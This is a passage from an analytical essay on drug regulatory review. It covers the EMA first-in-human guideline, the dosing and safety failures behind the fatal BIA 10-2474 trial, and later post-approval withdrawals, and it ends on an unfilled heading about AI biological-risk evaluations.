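In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first-in-human trials. NIBSC describes its findings as central to the new European rules. The guideline told sponsors to consider how a drug works, what its target does and whether the test animals are relevant. For high-risk drugs, it recommended calculating the MABEL, the lowest dose expected to have a biological effect. If this and the NOAEL gave different starting doses, the sponsor should normally use the lower one. The guideline also favoured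 giving the drug to one person first and observing them before treating others. The agency revised it in 2017, after the death in the BIA 10-2474 trial.

Slides published by PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, give a MABEL for TGN1412 of 0.005 milligrams per kilogram, one-twentieth of the dose the volunteers received. By the formula above, that dose would still occupy about a third of the receptors. Keeping occupancy to 10% would require a dose of about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram. The MABEL therefore depends on how small an effect the sponsor decides to count, and on having a test that can detect it. In 2006 the standard tests on human cells would have suggested that TGN1412 did very little, so a MABEL based on them could have been far too high, a weakness that a binding calculation did not have.

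TeGenero went bankrupt after the trial. Lachmann thought it would be a pity to abandon the antibody, which might still help patients under more carefully chosen conditions. A Russian company, TheraMAB, revived it as TAB08 and began a new trial in healthy volunteers at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, a thousandth of the Northwick Park dose. The volunteers did not have a cytokine storm. At low doses, the drug selectively activated regulatory T cells, as TeGenero had hoped.

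## BIA 10-2474, a fatal trial whose protocol met the rules

European regulators wrote their 2007 guideline on first-in-human trials to prevent a repeat of the TGN1412 trial. In June 2015 the French medicines agency (ANSM) authorised a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 that complied with the guideline. The Portuguese company Bial sponsored the trial, and the contract research company Biotrial ran it at its clinic in Rennes. By the end of that year 84 people had taken the drug without serious harm. In January 2016 six more people began taking 50 milligrams a day. One of them died, and four others developed neurological symptoms.

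### The drug and the agency's questions

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH (fatty acid amide hydrolase), an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Bial hoped that raising anandamide levels would relieve pain from damaged nerves. Companies had already developed more than ten FAAH blockers. None had reached the market, often because they did not work well enough, but there were no reports of brain damage. Their safety record was one of Bial's reasons for not treating its own drug as high-risk.

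Bial applied for authorisation on 30 April 2015 and received it on 26 June. D'Autume and Duhamel (2016) investigated the trial for IGAS, the French government's social affairs inspectorate, and found in *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation* that the review was more than a formality. The agency asked about impurities, about how the drug bound to human FAAH, and about whether it bound to other enzymes or receptors. Bial replied so promptly that the inspectors concluded it already had the data. They remarked that companies tend to give regulators only what the rules or the regulator's questions require, partly because extra data might prompt more questions and delay the decision. What the agency learned about other enzymes therefore depended partly on whether it asked about them.

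The agency asked for protocol changes only on contraception and did not comment on the plan for raising the dose. Its reviewers used an out-of-date template for their clinical report. The current template included a reminder to check the dosing intervals between volunteers and between groups.

An ethics committee in Brest also reviewed the trial and asked to approve the information sheets for the later stages once Bial had chosen the doses. Biotrial, acting for Bial, declined because the schedule was too tight. Biotrial had submitted 55 of the 72 drug trials that the committee examined from 2013 to 2015, and the committee's website had directed would-be volunteers to Biotrial. The inspectors found that the committee had reviewed the trial properly, but worried that its close relationship with Biotrial could make it less vigilant.

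### What the file held

A selective drug blocks its target at a much lower concentration than it needs to block other enzymes. In Bial's tests, BIA 10-2474 blocked other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration it needed to block FAAH, its target, according to ANSM's *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire (CSST) « Inhibiteurs de la FAAH »* (2016), written by a committee of outside scientists that the agency convened after the accident. A Pfizer drug of the same type halved FAAH's activity at 7.2 nanomolar, but it took more than 100,000 nanomolar, about 14,000 times as much, to do the same to about 20 related enzymes.

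Bial had also tested its drug against only eight enzymes besides FAAH. Three were serine hydrolases, the family of about 300 enzymes that includes FAAH. Johnson & Johnson had tested its own FAAH blocker against 50 enzymes. The ratio of 50 to 100 therefore applied to only a few enzymes, and the committee noted that it might be lower for others in the brain. The committee thought a broad screen of proteins would probably have been informative.

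The animal studies were more extensive than the rules required, covering mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. The committee found nothing in them that should have ruled out a human trial. But animals clearly tolerated BIA 10-2474 less well than rival FAAH blockers. Dogs developed lung damage, and the laboratory had to kill two of them early and reduce the dose for others. It also killed several monkeys on very high doses early. The studies of rival drugs had not required this. Three rodents on very high doses had damage in the hippocampus, a part of the brain later injured in the volunteers. The committee, wary of hindsight, thought such damage fairly common in rodent studies.

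The committee could compare BIA 10-2474 with rival drugs, which a reviewer with only Bial's file could not have done. It recommended a debate on wider access to data from first human trials, so that reviewers could compare a new drug with earlier ones of its type.

The investigator's brochure was poor. The committee found mistranslations, reversed figures and copying errors that made several passages hard to understand. Less than two of its 63 pages of laboratory and animal data dealt with whether the drug relieved pain. In one experiment, researchers injected an irritant into mice's paws and scored how much the mice licked them. The highest dose of BIA 10-2474 reduced the score by 41%, while gabapentin, an existing drug included for reference, reduced it by 76%. The chart in the brochure left out the gabapentin column and mislabelled the scores as seconds.

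The missing column mattered to the decision because reviewers have to weigh the risk to volunteers against a drug's likely value, and without it the brochure did not show that this drug had performed worse than an existing treatment. The column would not have revealed the risk of brain damage.

### From 0.25 to 100 milligrams

The highest planned dose came from the rat studies. Over three months, the rats' NOAEL was 10 milligrams per kilogram a day. The FDA's standard conversion multiplies a rat dose by 0.16, so for a 60-kilogram person the equivalent is

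10 × 0.16 × 60 = 96 milligrams

Bial started at 0.25 milligrams, about 1/400 of this dose, and planned to go up to 100 milligrams. European guidance did not require the company to use the more cautious MABEL method, because neither Bial nor the agency considered the drug high-risk.

Between July and October 2015, groups of eight volunteers, six on the drug and two on placebo, took single doses of 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 milligrams. The inspectors, whose account of the groups is more detailed than the committee's, found that Biotrial dosed one person on the drug and one on placebo before the others only at the lowest dose. The committee wrote that this happened at every dose. Another 12 people took 40 milligrams twice, about three weeks apart, to test the effect of food.

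Biotrial then gave new groups of the same size a daily dose for ten days. Everyone in each new group started on the same day.

| Daily dose | Dates | Increase | Neurological symptoms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 6 to 15 October 2015 | | None |
| 5 mg | 28 October to 6 November | 2 times | None |
| 10 mg | 17 to 26 November | 2 times | Blurred vision, twice each in two people |
| 20 mg | 9 to 18 December | 2 times | Headaches in one or two people |
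| 50 mg | 6 to 11 January 2016 | 2.5 times | One death, symptoms in four others |
| 100 mg | Planned | 2 times | |

The animal data had suggested that the drug would completely block FAAH in people at between 10 and 40 milligrams. In the volunteers, 0.25 milligrams blocked about half of the enzyme's activity and 5 milligrams nearly all of it. The committee concluded that people were about ten times as sensitive as the animal studies had implied, and that nobody could have anticipated this when the agency approved the trial. That may be too generous, because 0.3 milligrams per kilogram had already produced the maximum effect in monkeys. Under the body-surface conversion described for TGN1412, that dose is equivalent to about 6 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person, close to the 5 milligrams that blocked nearly all of the enzyme's activity in the volunteers.

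Either way, the human results made the rest of the plan hard to defend. Once a drug has blocked all of its target, a higher dose can only add effects elsewhere. At 50 milligrams the volunteers were taking about ten times the dose that blocked nearly all their FAAH, and 200 times the dose that blocked half of it. Suppose another enzyme needs 50 to 100 times FAAH's concentration before the drug blocks half of it. By the formula used earlier for TGN1412's receptors, the share of that enzyme blocked at 50 milligrams would be

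200 ÷ (200 + 50) = 80%, or 200 ÷ (200 + 100) ≈ 67%

With Pfizer's ratio of 14,000, the share would be about 1%. This estimate is rough because it assumes the laboratory ratio also holds in the human brain. If human FAAH was ten times as sensitive as expected and the other enzymes were not, the ratio would be ten times higher and the drug would block only 17 to 29% of them, which would still be a substantial unintended effect.

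Biotrial was collecting the blood samples needed to measure the effect on FAAH. Bird, Bailey and colleagues argued in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that the results should have informed the later single doses, and certainly the repeated ones. All four authors had served on the Royal Statistical Society's working party after TGN1412. They cited a report in *Nature* that the trial team had failed to check data before raising the dose.

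The approved protocol did not specify any of the repeated doses, and Bial and Biotrial chose 50 milligrams themselves. If Bial had applied separately for the repeated-dose stage, it would have had to show the agency the single-dose results. Because the agency approved both stages together, it never had to review any human data before the accident.

### The step from 20 to 50 milligrams

The volunteers who took 20 milligrams a day finished on 18 December, 19 days before the next group started on 50 milligrams a day. Bial and Biotrial did not yet have blood-level results from the 20-milligram group, so they relied on those from the 10-milligram group, in which daily dosing had raised exposure to the drug to about 1.7 times that of a single dose. At that ratio, 50 milligrams a day should have produced about the same exposure as a single dose of 85 milligrams (50 × 1.7), and six volunteers had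 already taken a single dose of 100 milligrams without serious harm.

This left little room for error. If the body removes a constant fraction of a drug each hour, taking it daily multiplies exposure by

1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−24/*h*))

where *h* is the half-life, the number of hours it takes to remove half the drug. A half-life of 24 hours gives a factor of 2, which would have put 50 milligrams a day level with the single dose of 100. The observed factor of 1.7 implies a half-life of about 19 hours. But the half-life measured after the single 100-milligram dose averaged about 10 hours, which gives a factor of only 1.2. The drug was therefore already accumulating more than the single doses would have suggested.

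The drug accumulated further at 50 milligrams, where some volunteers' blood levels were still rising slightly at the fifth and sixth doses. ANSM's committee found the same pattern beginning at 20 milligrams, in results that Bial and Biotrial had not waited for. The committee also criticised the two companies for relying on averages, which can hide one person who clears the drug slowly. Bial replied that the variation between volunteers was ordinary and that the earlier doses had given enough assurance of safety. The inspectors said they could not settle this disagreement.

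The protocol required Bial and Biotrial to consider the "available" blood-level results from earlier groups. The inspectors read this as allowing the companies to proceed without the latest results, though they thought the 50 milligram dose was not cautious enough. Bird and colleagues thought Biotrial had departed from the protocol. The word "available" makes the inspectors' reading easier to defend, but it also made the requirement very weak, because a company could meet it by starting the next group before the results arrived.

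The committee objected that the plan did not take smaller steps as the dose rose, as a cautious plan would. It doubled the dose each time and then multiplied it by 2.5. The European guideline said only that increases should "proceed with caution", taking account of the risks identified before the trial. According to one press account, the man who died had told his partner that Biotrial's team chose 50 milligrams instead of 40 because they expected too little effect at 40. This account is second-hand, but neither French report gives the written reasons for the decision.

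### A stopping rule that needed four people

The protocol listed four conditions under which Bial and Biotrial should stop raising the dose. One was the same kind of severe reaction to the drug in at least four members of a group. The other three were changes in laboratory results, in vital signs such as blood pressure, and in heart tracings, each in at least six people. Only six people in each group took the drug, so all of them would have had to be affected to meet any of these three conditions.

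This protocol defined a severe reaction as one that prevented normal daily activities. If a drug has a 50% chance of causing such a reaction in each person who takes it, the chance that at least four out of six people are affected is 22/64, so the rule would be triggered only about a third of the time. If the chance for each person is one in three, the rule would be triggered 10% of the time. Even the accident might not have triggered it, because only three of the volunteers became gravely ill.

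These were minimum conditions, and Bial and Biotrial could stop for other reasons. But the rule covered only whether the next group could have a higher dose, not when to stop dosing people already in a group or what to do after a single serious event, one that kills someone, threatens their life or puts them in hospital. D'Autume and Duhamel found that other protocols set dose increases to stop when a third of the group had severe reactions, and that in at least one trial of a FAAH blocker they would have stopped after one serious event.

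The people applying the rule worked for Bial and Biotrial, and they decided that the blurred vision of two volunteers in the 10-milligram group was unrelated to the drug. The committee did not criticise this decision, and nobody had the same problem at 20 milligrams. However, Bird and colleagues cite a report in *Le Figaro* that a later brain scan of one of the two volunteers showed a stroke, which may have happened around the time of the trial. The committee had written in April 2016 that follow-up of the earlier volunteers had revealed nothing attributable to the drug. A stroke in one person could easily be a coincidence, but a safety committee independent of the sponsor might have asked for a neurological examination before the trial went on to 20 milligrams.

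### 10 and 11 January 2016

The volunteers began taking their fifth dose at 8 a.m. on Sunday 10 January. At about 9 a.m. one man reported a minor complaint. At about 11 a.m. he had different symptoms, which in retrospect could have been signs of a brain problem, but they had passed by the time a doctor saw him at about noon. Between 3 and 4 p.m. the doctor saw him walking about and did not examine him. He then slept until 6.30 p.m.

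When he woke, other volunteers alerted a staff member. A duty doctor who had started at 6 p.m. found alarming signs and spoke to the on-call investigator at 6.56 p.m. The investigator asked for a second examination half an hour later. Just before 8 p.m. the investigator consulted another Biotrial doctor, and they decided to send the man to Rennes University Hospital, less than a kilometre away. The ambulance arrived at 8.46 p.m., and the hospital registered him at 9.28 p.m.

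At about 10 p.m. a hospital doctor asked whether Biotrial could take the man back, because the hospital was short of beds. The duty doctor refused, believing that Biotrial could not monitor him properly. The hospital scanned the man's brain that night, but had no MRI service until morning.

At 5.12 a.m. on Monday the volunteer in hospital scored 14 on the Glasgow coma scale, where 15 means fully alert. At 7.30 a.m. the hospital called back the junior neurologist who had seen him during the night. At about 7.55 a.m. Biotrial's duty doctor handed over to the colleague who was to give the next doses, and mentioned having refused to take the man back. Nobody at Biotrial had phoned the hospital to ask how he was when the seven remaining volunteers, five of them on the drug, took their sixth dose at 8 a.m.

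When a Biotrial doctor phoned the hospital at about 9 a.m., staff said the man was having an MRI. By 9.56 a.m. his score had fallen to 8, which doctors usually regard as a coma. The principal investigator went to the intensive care unit at about noon and learned that the drug was one possible cause. Biotrial then checked the man's treatment code, which showed that he was on the drug. That afternoon, Biotrial and Bial agreed to stop dosing.

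He died on 17 January. Hospital records show that a second volunteer arrived on the evening of 12 January, went back to Biotrial that night and returned to the hospital the next day. Two more arrived on 13 January and another on 14 January. The last, who had no symptoms, arrived on 15 January as a precaution.

One of the volunteers who went to hospital on 13 January had developed symptoms on 8 January but did not tell a Biotrial doctor until the evening of 12 January. Biotrial staff regularly asked about side effects, but the protocol did not include the tests of memory and thinking that some trials of rival FAAH blockers had used. Such tests might have revealed a problem two days before the first man went to hospital.

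### Whether Biotrial suspected the drug

The two French reports differ on whether Biotrial had accepted a possible link with the drug before it gave the sixth dose. ANSM's committee inferred that it had not, because Biotrial dosed the other volunteers without waiting for the hospital's findings. The inspectors concluded that it had, because the duty doctor's letter, sent to the hospital with the patient, mentioned such a link. Bird and colleagues, who relied on a press report of the letter, wrote that the doctor had asked whether the drug might be related.

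The letter is better evidence of what Biotrial's doctor thought than an inference from what colleagues did the next morning. The committee's task was also to explain the injuries, not to inspect Biotrial. Both reports could still be partly right if one doctor raised the possibility and the people responsible for the next dose did not consider it. Staff told the inspectors that they had expected the man to come back, that the hospital had not called, and that "nobody asked themselves the question".

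Biotrial formally reported the accident to the agency on Thursday 14 January, three days after dosing stopped. French law gave companies up to seven days to report an unexpected life-threatening reaction, but required them to report without delay any new fact affecting volunteers' safety. Biotrial relied on the seven-day limit, arguing that stopping the drug had been only a precaution because nobody had established that the drug was responsible.

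The inspectors rejected this argument because a sponsor does not need proof of cause to have a safety concern, and because people in other trials might have been taking similar drugs, and the agency could not protect them until it knew. The inspectors accepted that the law was unclear and that Biotrial had already taken the most important step for its own volunteers. The contract between Bial and Biotrial did not make clear which company should make such reports.

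### A proper authorisation and a list of failings

D'Autume and Duhamel saw no reason to question the authorisation. They found that the laboratory and animal data were sufficient, and that the protocol broke no rules and followed common practice. But they concluded that the protocol had not protected the volunteers well enough, because it left too much to the discretion of Bial and Biotrial.

The inspectors identified three major failings after the first man fell ill. Biotrial gave the other volunteers another dose without finding out how he was. It did not tell them what had happened or ask whether they still consented to take part. Bial and Biotrial were late in informing the agency. Biotrial answered that no law required it to seek news from the hospital, that the hospital's doctors had a duty to inform it, and that no significant new medical information was known at 8 a.m. The inspectors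 replied that Biotrial lacked this information because it had not asked the hospital.

The inspectors' finding on the authorisation is less independent than it seems. They relied mainly on members of the committee the agency had convened for the laboratory and animal data. That committee had no mandate to judge the authorisation, partly because some of its members regularly worked with the agency. The inspectors recommended that independent international experts reconsider whether the drug should have been classed as high-risk.

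The committee agreed that the file and protocol had complied with the rules, but "more in the letter than in the spirit". Its criticism applies best to the later doses, since the first dose was cautious by the usual standard and harmed nobody. The 2007 guideline concentrated on the first dose and covered later doses in much less detail. By the time the fourteenth group of volunteers was dosed, Bial and Biotrial had human results that could have changed the plan.

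### What injured the volunteers

The committee was certain that the drug was responsible. Brain scans of four volunteers showed the same kind of damage on both sides of the brain, in the hippocampus and the brainstem, and it matched no known disease. Infection, food, recreational drugs and a shared genetic trait were all unlikely explanations. For example, about 38% of people carry two forms of FAAH, so the chance that six unrelated volunteers would all do so is 0.38⁶, or about 0.3%.

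Blocking FAAH was also an unlikely cause, since other drugs had blocked it safely. The committee thought BIA 10-2474 had most likely built up in the brain and attached to something else, perhaps other serine hydrolases. Alternatively, a fragment of the molecule might have broken off and attached to brain proteins.

In 2017 Annelot van Esbroeck and colleagues published a much broader screen in the journal *Science*. They used chemical probes that attach to working enzymes, so an enzyme that the drug had blocked gave a weaker signal. In human cells and tissues, BIA 10-2474 blocked several fat-processing enzymes that Pfizer's drug did not. Unlike Pfizer's drug, it also substantially changed the fats in laboratory-grown human nerve cells.

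The experiments make the committee's main explanation more plausible. They showed that the drug could disturb the chemistry of nerve cells, but not that this disturbance caused the volunteers' injuries. They also did not rule out the fragment explanation or explain why animals on far higher doses had not suffered the same pattern of damage. They did show that a broader screen could have found other targets.

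In June 2016 the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into involuntary manslaughter. The prosecutor said the autopsy had found a previously undetected disease of the blood vessels inside the dead man's skull, which could explain his death. The disease might explain why he fared worse than the other volunteers, but not why three of them had similar damage on their scans.

### The 2017 guideline

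The European Medicines Agency published a draft revision of its guideline in November 2016. The agency advised dosing one person in every group, or one on the drug and one on placebo, before the others. It also told sponsors to review all relevant data from one group before starting the next. Bird and colleagues called the draft a substantial improvement but wanted stricter precautions within and between groups.

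The agency adopted the final version in July 2017. It covers repeated doses and multi-stage trials as well as the first dose. Sponsors have to justify the highest dose in advance, taking into account the point at which the drug fully affects its target. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug, or after severe reactions in two members of the same group.

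Under that rule, the first man's admission to hospital could have stopped the trial on the evening of 10 January. The others would have been spared their sixth dose, but perhaps not their injuries, since he fell ill after five doses. The rule still depends on someone at the trial site recognising that the drug might be responsible and telling the staff due to give the next dose.

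## How much of the harm reviewers could have seen

The four cases differ both in what reviewers had in front of them and in how the harm came to light.

| | Rofecoxib | Rosiglitazone | TGN1412 | BIA 10-2474 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approval for sale, 1999 | Approval for sale, 1999 (US) and 2000 (Europe) | Permission for a first human trial, 2006 | Permission for a first human trial, 2015 |
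| In the file | A weak excess of heart problems in 1999; 20 heart attacks against 4 in VIGOR from June 2000 | Weight gain, fluid retention, higher LDL cholesterol; in Europe, extra heart failure with insulin | A brochure that named cytokine release as a risk | Poor selectivity, tested on only eight other enzymes; a stopping rule that needed four severe reactions |
| What reviewers could have worked out | By 2001, that naproxen could not explain most of the excess | Almost nothing about heart attacks in 1999; a probable increase by August 2006 | That the first dose would fill most of the target receptors, and that ten-minute gaps were too short | That the top doses went far beyond full effect, if they had seen the human results from autumn 2015 |
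| What nobody had | A long trial designed to count heart attacks | A large blinded trial designed to count heart attacks | The difference between human and macaque memory T cells | A broad screen of the drug's effects on other human enzymes |
| What revealed the harm | A further trial, APPROVe | Two outsiders using published trial summaries | The volunteers' injuries | The volunteers' injuries |
| How long it took | Five years from approval, four from the VIGOR data | Eight years from US approval, nine months from the FDA's receipt of GSK's pooled analysis | About an hour from the first infusion | Six months from the first dose, five days into the 50-milligram group |

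Another trial settled the dispute over rofecoxib, and an analysis published by outside researchers forced a response on rosiglitazone. In the two volunteer trials, the injuries were the first clear evidence of harm in people.

Extra heart attacks caused by a drug can stay hidden among ordinary ones for years. But TGN1412 made all six men who received it ill within about an hour and a half, so their safety depended much more on how quickly staff could stop dosing than on anyone's skill at finding faint patterns.

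### The hindsight objection

A large safety file can easily look damning after an accident, as the committee that ANSM convened after the Rennes trial explained. Toxicologists give some animals far higher doses than any person will take, and most animals on the highest doses develop some damage, often visible only after death. An investigator who searches the file for damage like the volunteers' will probably find some, whether or not the damage in animals predicted harm to people.

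The animal findings in the BIA 10-2474 file can look like a convincing warning to someone who knows what happened to the volunteers. Three rodents had damage in the hippocampus, and a few monkeys on 100 milligrams per kilogram a day had abnormal nerve fibres in the medulla, which is part of the brainstem. The hippocampus and brainstem were also the regions injured in the volunteers.

The laboratories had examined 40 organs in each of four species. If each organ had a 5% chance of showing incidental damage in each species, you would expect about eight such findings even with a harmless drug. The affected rodents had shown no neurological symptoms. The two pathologists who re-examined the monkey tissue for Bial described what they saw in different terms. The committee studied photographs of the tissue and still found nothing that should have alarmed a reviewer.

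These four cases are famous because people were harmed, so they also cannot show how often similar warnings appear in the files of drugs that turn out to be safe. Downing and colleagues (2017) studied a less selective sample, the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to their abstract, reproduced by katheride in *Hot Topics*, a college library's research page, only three were withdrawn for safety reasons over a median follow-up of 11.7 years.

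Suppose all three withdrawn drugs had a weak warning in their files, like the slight excess of heart problems in rofecoxib's six-week studies, and a fifth of the other 219 drugs did too. A reviewer who refused every drug with such a warning would have refused 47 drugs to stop three. The one-fifth is invented, but it would have to fall to about 1.4% for half of the refused drugs to be the withdrawn ones.

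This is a strong argument against refusing drugs on weak warnings, but a much weaker one against less burdensome responses, such as ordering a safety trial or making staff wait two hours between volunteers. A regulator can reasonably take those steps even if most of the warnings turn out to be false.

### How often problems emerge later

Withdrawals are only a small share of the safety events that follow approval. Downing and colleagues counted 123 new safety events affecting 71 of the 222 drugs, or 32%. These were three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

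Reviewers could not have seen many of the harms behind that 32%, so the figure is not their error rate. The Hospitalist notes that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Some events may also concern risks that reviewers had identified but could not yet measure. But the count omits any harm that nobody has detected. Rofecoxib's harm would have gone undetected for its first few years if Merck had not run VIGOR.

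The study gives some support to the idea that review quality matters. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, perhaps because reviewers were hurrying or because those files were harder to judge. Speed alone does not seem to be the problem, since drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of events. Such averages are a poor guide to any single drug, though, as rofecoxib's review took only about six months.

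Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, extended the count in February 2026 to 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, of which 130 (23.2%) had been subject to FDA safety action. To see whether the powers that Congress gave the agency after rofecoxib had made a difference, they compared drugs approved before and after the law took effect. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones. The confidence interval for the ratio just includes no change, and the comparison is hard to interpret because fewer actions could mean either safer drugs or a less active regulator. When the FDA acted within five years, it acted sooner on the later drugs, after a median of 1.8 years instead of 3.1.

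Among drugs approved after October 2013, those for which the FDA had ordered a safety study at approval reached their first safety action in about a third of the time taken by drugs without one. The reviewers may have correctly guessed which drugs would cause trouble, or the studies may have found problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and either would be a good reason to order such studies.

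The best figures on trials in healthy volunteers come from Emanuel and colleagues (2015), whose results Penn Today summarises. They examined 394 early trials that Pfizer ran at three sites between 2004 and 2011, in which healthy people took part 11,028 times. There were 34 serious adverse events (0.31%), 11 related to the drug and seven to study procedures. No volunteer died or suffered a lasting disability because of a drug.

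Emanuel concluded that claims of high risk had essentially no empirical support. That is fair for the average volunteer, but the figures are less reassuring about rare disasters. By the rule of three, the chance of death or lasting disability could be as high as 1 in 3,700 each time someone takes part. Counting people also understates the uncertainty, because a dangerous drug tends to injure several members of the same group. If we count trials instead, finding no disasters in 394 trials is compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 130. The trials also came from one large company, and may not represent what happens when a small company tests an unusual drug.

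### A painkiller the FDA refused

Review also stops drugs, and those decisions attract less attention because they leave no injured patients to count. In December 2003 Merck applied to sell etoricoxib (Arcoxia), a painkiller of the same type as rofecoxib (Merck, 2007). Studies had linked the drug to raised blood pressure and swelling, which can lead to heart problems (The Washington Times, 2007). An FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 1 against approval, and two weeks later, in April 2007, the agency refused to approve the drug without more evidence that its benefits outweighed its risks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *FDA rejects Merck's Arcoxia*, 2007).

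Nobody can say how much harm this prevented. If etoricoxib carried the same risk as rofecoxib did in APPROVe, a million people taking it for a year would have had about 6,000 extra heart attacks and strokes, but its actual risk may have been different.

Confidential review was only partly responsible for this success. Etoricoxib was still under review when Merck withdrew rofecoxib, so the FDA knew which harm to look for. Outside experts also debated the drug at a day-long meeting, and the agency published the transcript (FDA, *Arthritis Advisory Committee (AAC) Meeting*, 2007). Etoricoxib was already on sale in 63 other countries, where regulators had presumably seen much of the same evidence and accepted the risk. American and European regulators had disagreed in a similar way over rosiglitazone. The main change at the FDA between 1999 and 2007 was in how much reassurance it demanded about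 heart risks.

### Voxelotor and other recent withdrawals

Voxelotor (Oxbryta) treated the anaemia caused by sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder of the red blood cells. EMA reports that European regulators authorised it in February 2022. The main trial had shown no difference between the drug and placebo in deaths or in the disease's sudden attacks of severe pain.

Two later trials of voxelotor showed signs of harm. In one, among people at higher risk of stroke, eight children died on voxelotor and two on placebo. In the other, among patients with leg ulcers, one patient on voxelotor and none on placebo died in the first 12 weeks. Eight more died in the next 12 weeks, when everyone was taking the drug. Patients on voxelotor also had more attacks of pain in both trials.

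The death counts were small. If the groups in the first trial were the same size and the drug had no effect, eight or more of the ten deaths would have fallen in the voxelotor group about 5% of the time. The eight later deaths in the second trial had no comparison group. Even so, European regulators opened a review on 29 July 2024. Pfizer (2024) announced a worldwide withdrawal on 25 September, and the agency's committee recommended suspension the next day.

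By the same calculation, chance would produce VIGOR's result of 20 heart attacks against 4 in fewer than one in a thousand trials, yet the FDA took 22 months to change rofecoxib's label. The comparison is a little unfair, because the dispute over VIGOR was about naproxen, not chance, and because deaths among children demand a faster response. But it shows that a regulator can act before the evidence is conclusive. Part of the evidence against voxelotor later weakened, when the final analysis of two patient registries did not confirm their earlier suggestion that pain attacks became more frequent on the drug. The committee kept the suspension because of the trials, although it could not explain how the drug did harm.

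It is hard to say that reviewers missed a harm when voxelotor was approved, because the file showed no excess of deaths. A reviewer could still have asked how the drug would affect patients sicker than those in the main trial.

Andexxa, which AstraZeneca stopped selling in the United States in December 2025, is close to the opposite case. It reverses the effect of two blood thinners in patients with life-threatening bleeding, so the obvious danger is clots. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2018, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The label carried a boxed warning about clots from the start. In the required trial, 14.6% of patients on Andexxa had clots, compared with 6.9% of those on usual care, and 2.5% died of them, compared with 0.9%, according to AABB's *AstraZeneca Withdraws Factor Xa Reversal Agent From US Market*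 (2025).

In this case, reviewers identified the harm, warned doctors and ordered the trial that would measure it, none of which the FDA did when it approved rofecoxib. This drug still stayed on sale for seven years. That may have been a reasonable risk for patients who might otherwise bleed to death, but it exposed the patients treated in those years to the harm.

Accelerated approval can leave reviewers without a control group. The cancer drug Tazverik received accelerated approval in 2020 based on trials in which every patient took the drug (Medical Brief, *Cancer drug pulled from market over safety concerns*, 2026). Many of those patients had already been treated for lymphoma, so a reviewer who saw a new blood cancer could not easily have told what caused it. Ipsen withdrew the drug in 2026 after a controlled trial found new blood cancers in 5.7% of patients taking it and none in the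 control group (Singh Deo, *Ipsen Voluntarily Withdraws Tazverik*, 2026).

Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate of later safety events as other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety action on 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, but it counts ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52.

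### A file that regulators no longer trust

All of this assumes that the file is true. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, in October 2021. In 2026 the agency's drug centre proposed to withdraw that approval. FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) alleges that the application contained untrue statements of material fact and that there is no longer substantial evidence that the drug works.

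Reviewers had identified liver damage as a key risk of Tavneos before approval, according to an FDA statement quoted in Lachman Consultants' *FDA Proposes to Withdraw Approval of Tavneos NDA* (2026). The FDA has since identified 76 cases of serious liver injury among patients, according to Global Genes. But reviewers had weighed that risk against a benefit that may not exist. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the main trial in June 2026 over how the data had been handled before approval, and Health Canada decided that the remaining evidence could not support keeping the drug on sale. *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that the European Union revoked the drug's authorisation in August. Amgen (2026), which owns the company that developed Tavneos, disputes the FDA's case and argues that the evidence as a whole supports approval.

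If the FDA is right, more careful reading would not have helped reviewers much. They would have needed to check how the company produced its results, which is a different job from assessing them.

### Which criticisms survive

Criticism for skipping a precaution does not depend on hindsight if someone with the same information made it at the time, if others in the same position took the precaution, or if the precaution required so little money or effort that it made sense without any prediction of harm.

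The delay over rofecoxib still deserves criticism, because the FDA's own reviewers had made the case for acting in writing by February 2001. The 1999 approval is easier to defend, except that it did not require Merck to study the heart risk.

Rosiglitazone is the weakest example of a missed harm, because nobody could have found an increase in heart attacks in the 1999 file, and the drug may not have caused one. It is still fair to criticize its release without a long-term study of heart disease, because a European adviser raised that concern before Europe approved the drug. It is also fair to criticize the FDA for staying publicly silent for nine months, because European regulators had the same signal and soon updated the label.

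Only hindsight suggests that TGN1412's reviewers should have predicted the cytokine storm from the monkey data. Criticism of the dose also relies partly on hindsight, since calculating receptor occupancy was not yet routine. But reviewers can fairly be faulted for accepting ten-minute gaps between volunteers, even if such designs were common, because waiting longer would have added only a few hours.

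Reviewers could not have foreseen the brain damage in Rennes from the file, and authorising the trial was largely justified, but continuing to 50 milligrams was not. According to ANSM's committee, trials of other FAAH blockers had planned to adjust their doses based on volunteers' results, so this precaution was already known. The single-dose groups had shown that the body took longer to clear the drug as the dose rose. The French agency had also recommended in 2006 limiting how many volunteers receive a new drug at the same time, unless the sponsor could justify doing otherwise. Bial and Biotrial deserve most of this criticism because only they had the human results, and the agency deserves some for approving both stages at once.

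## How AI models are assessed for biological weapons risk, and who sees the results

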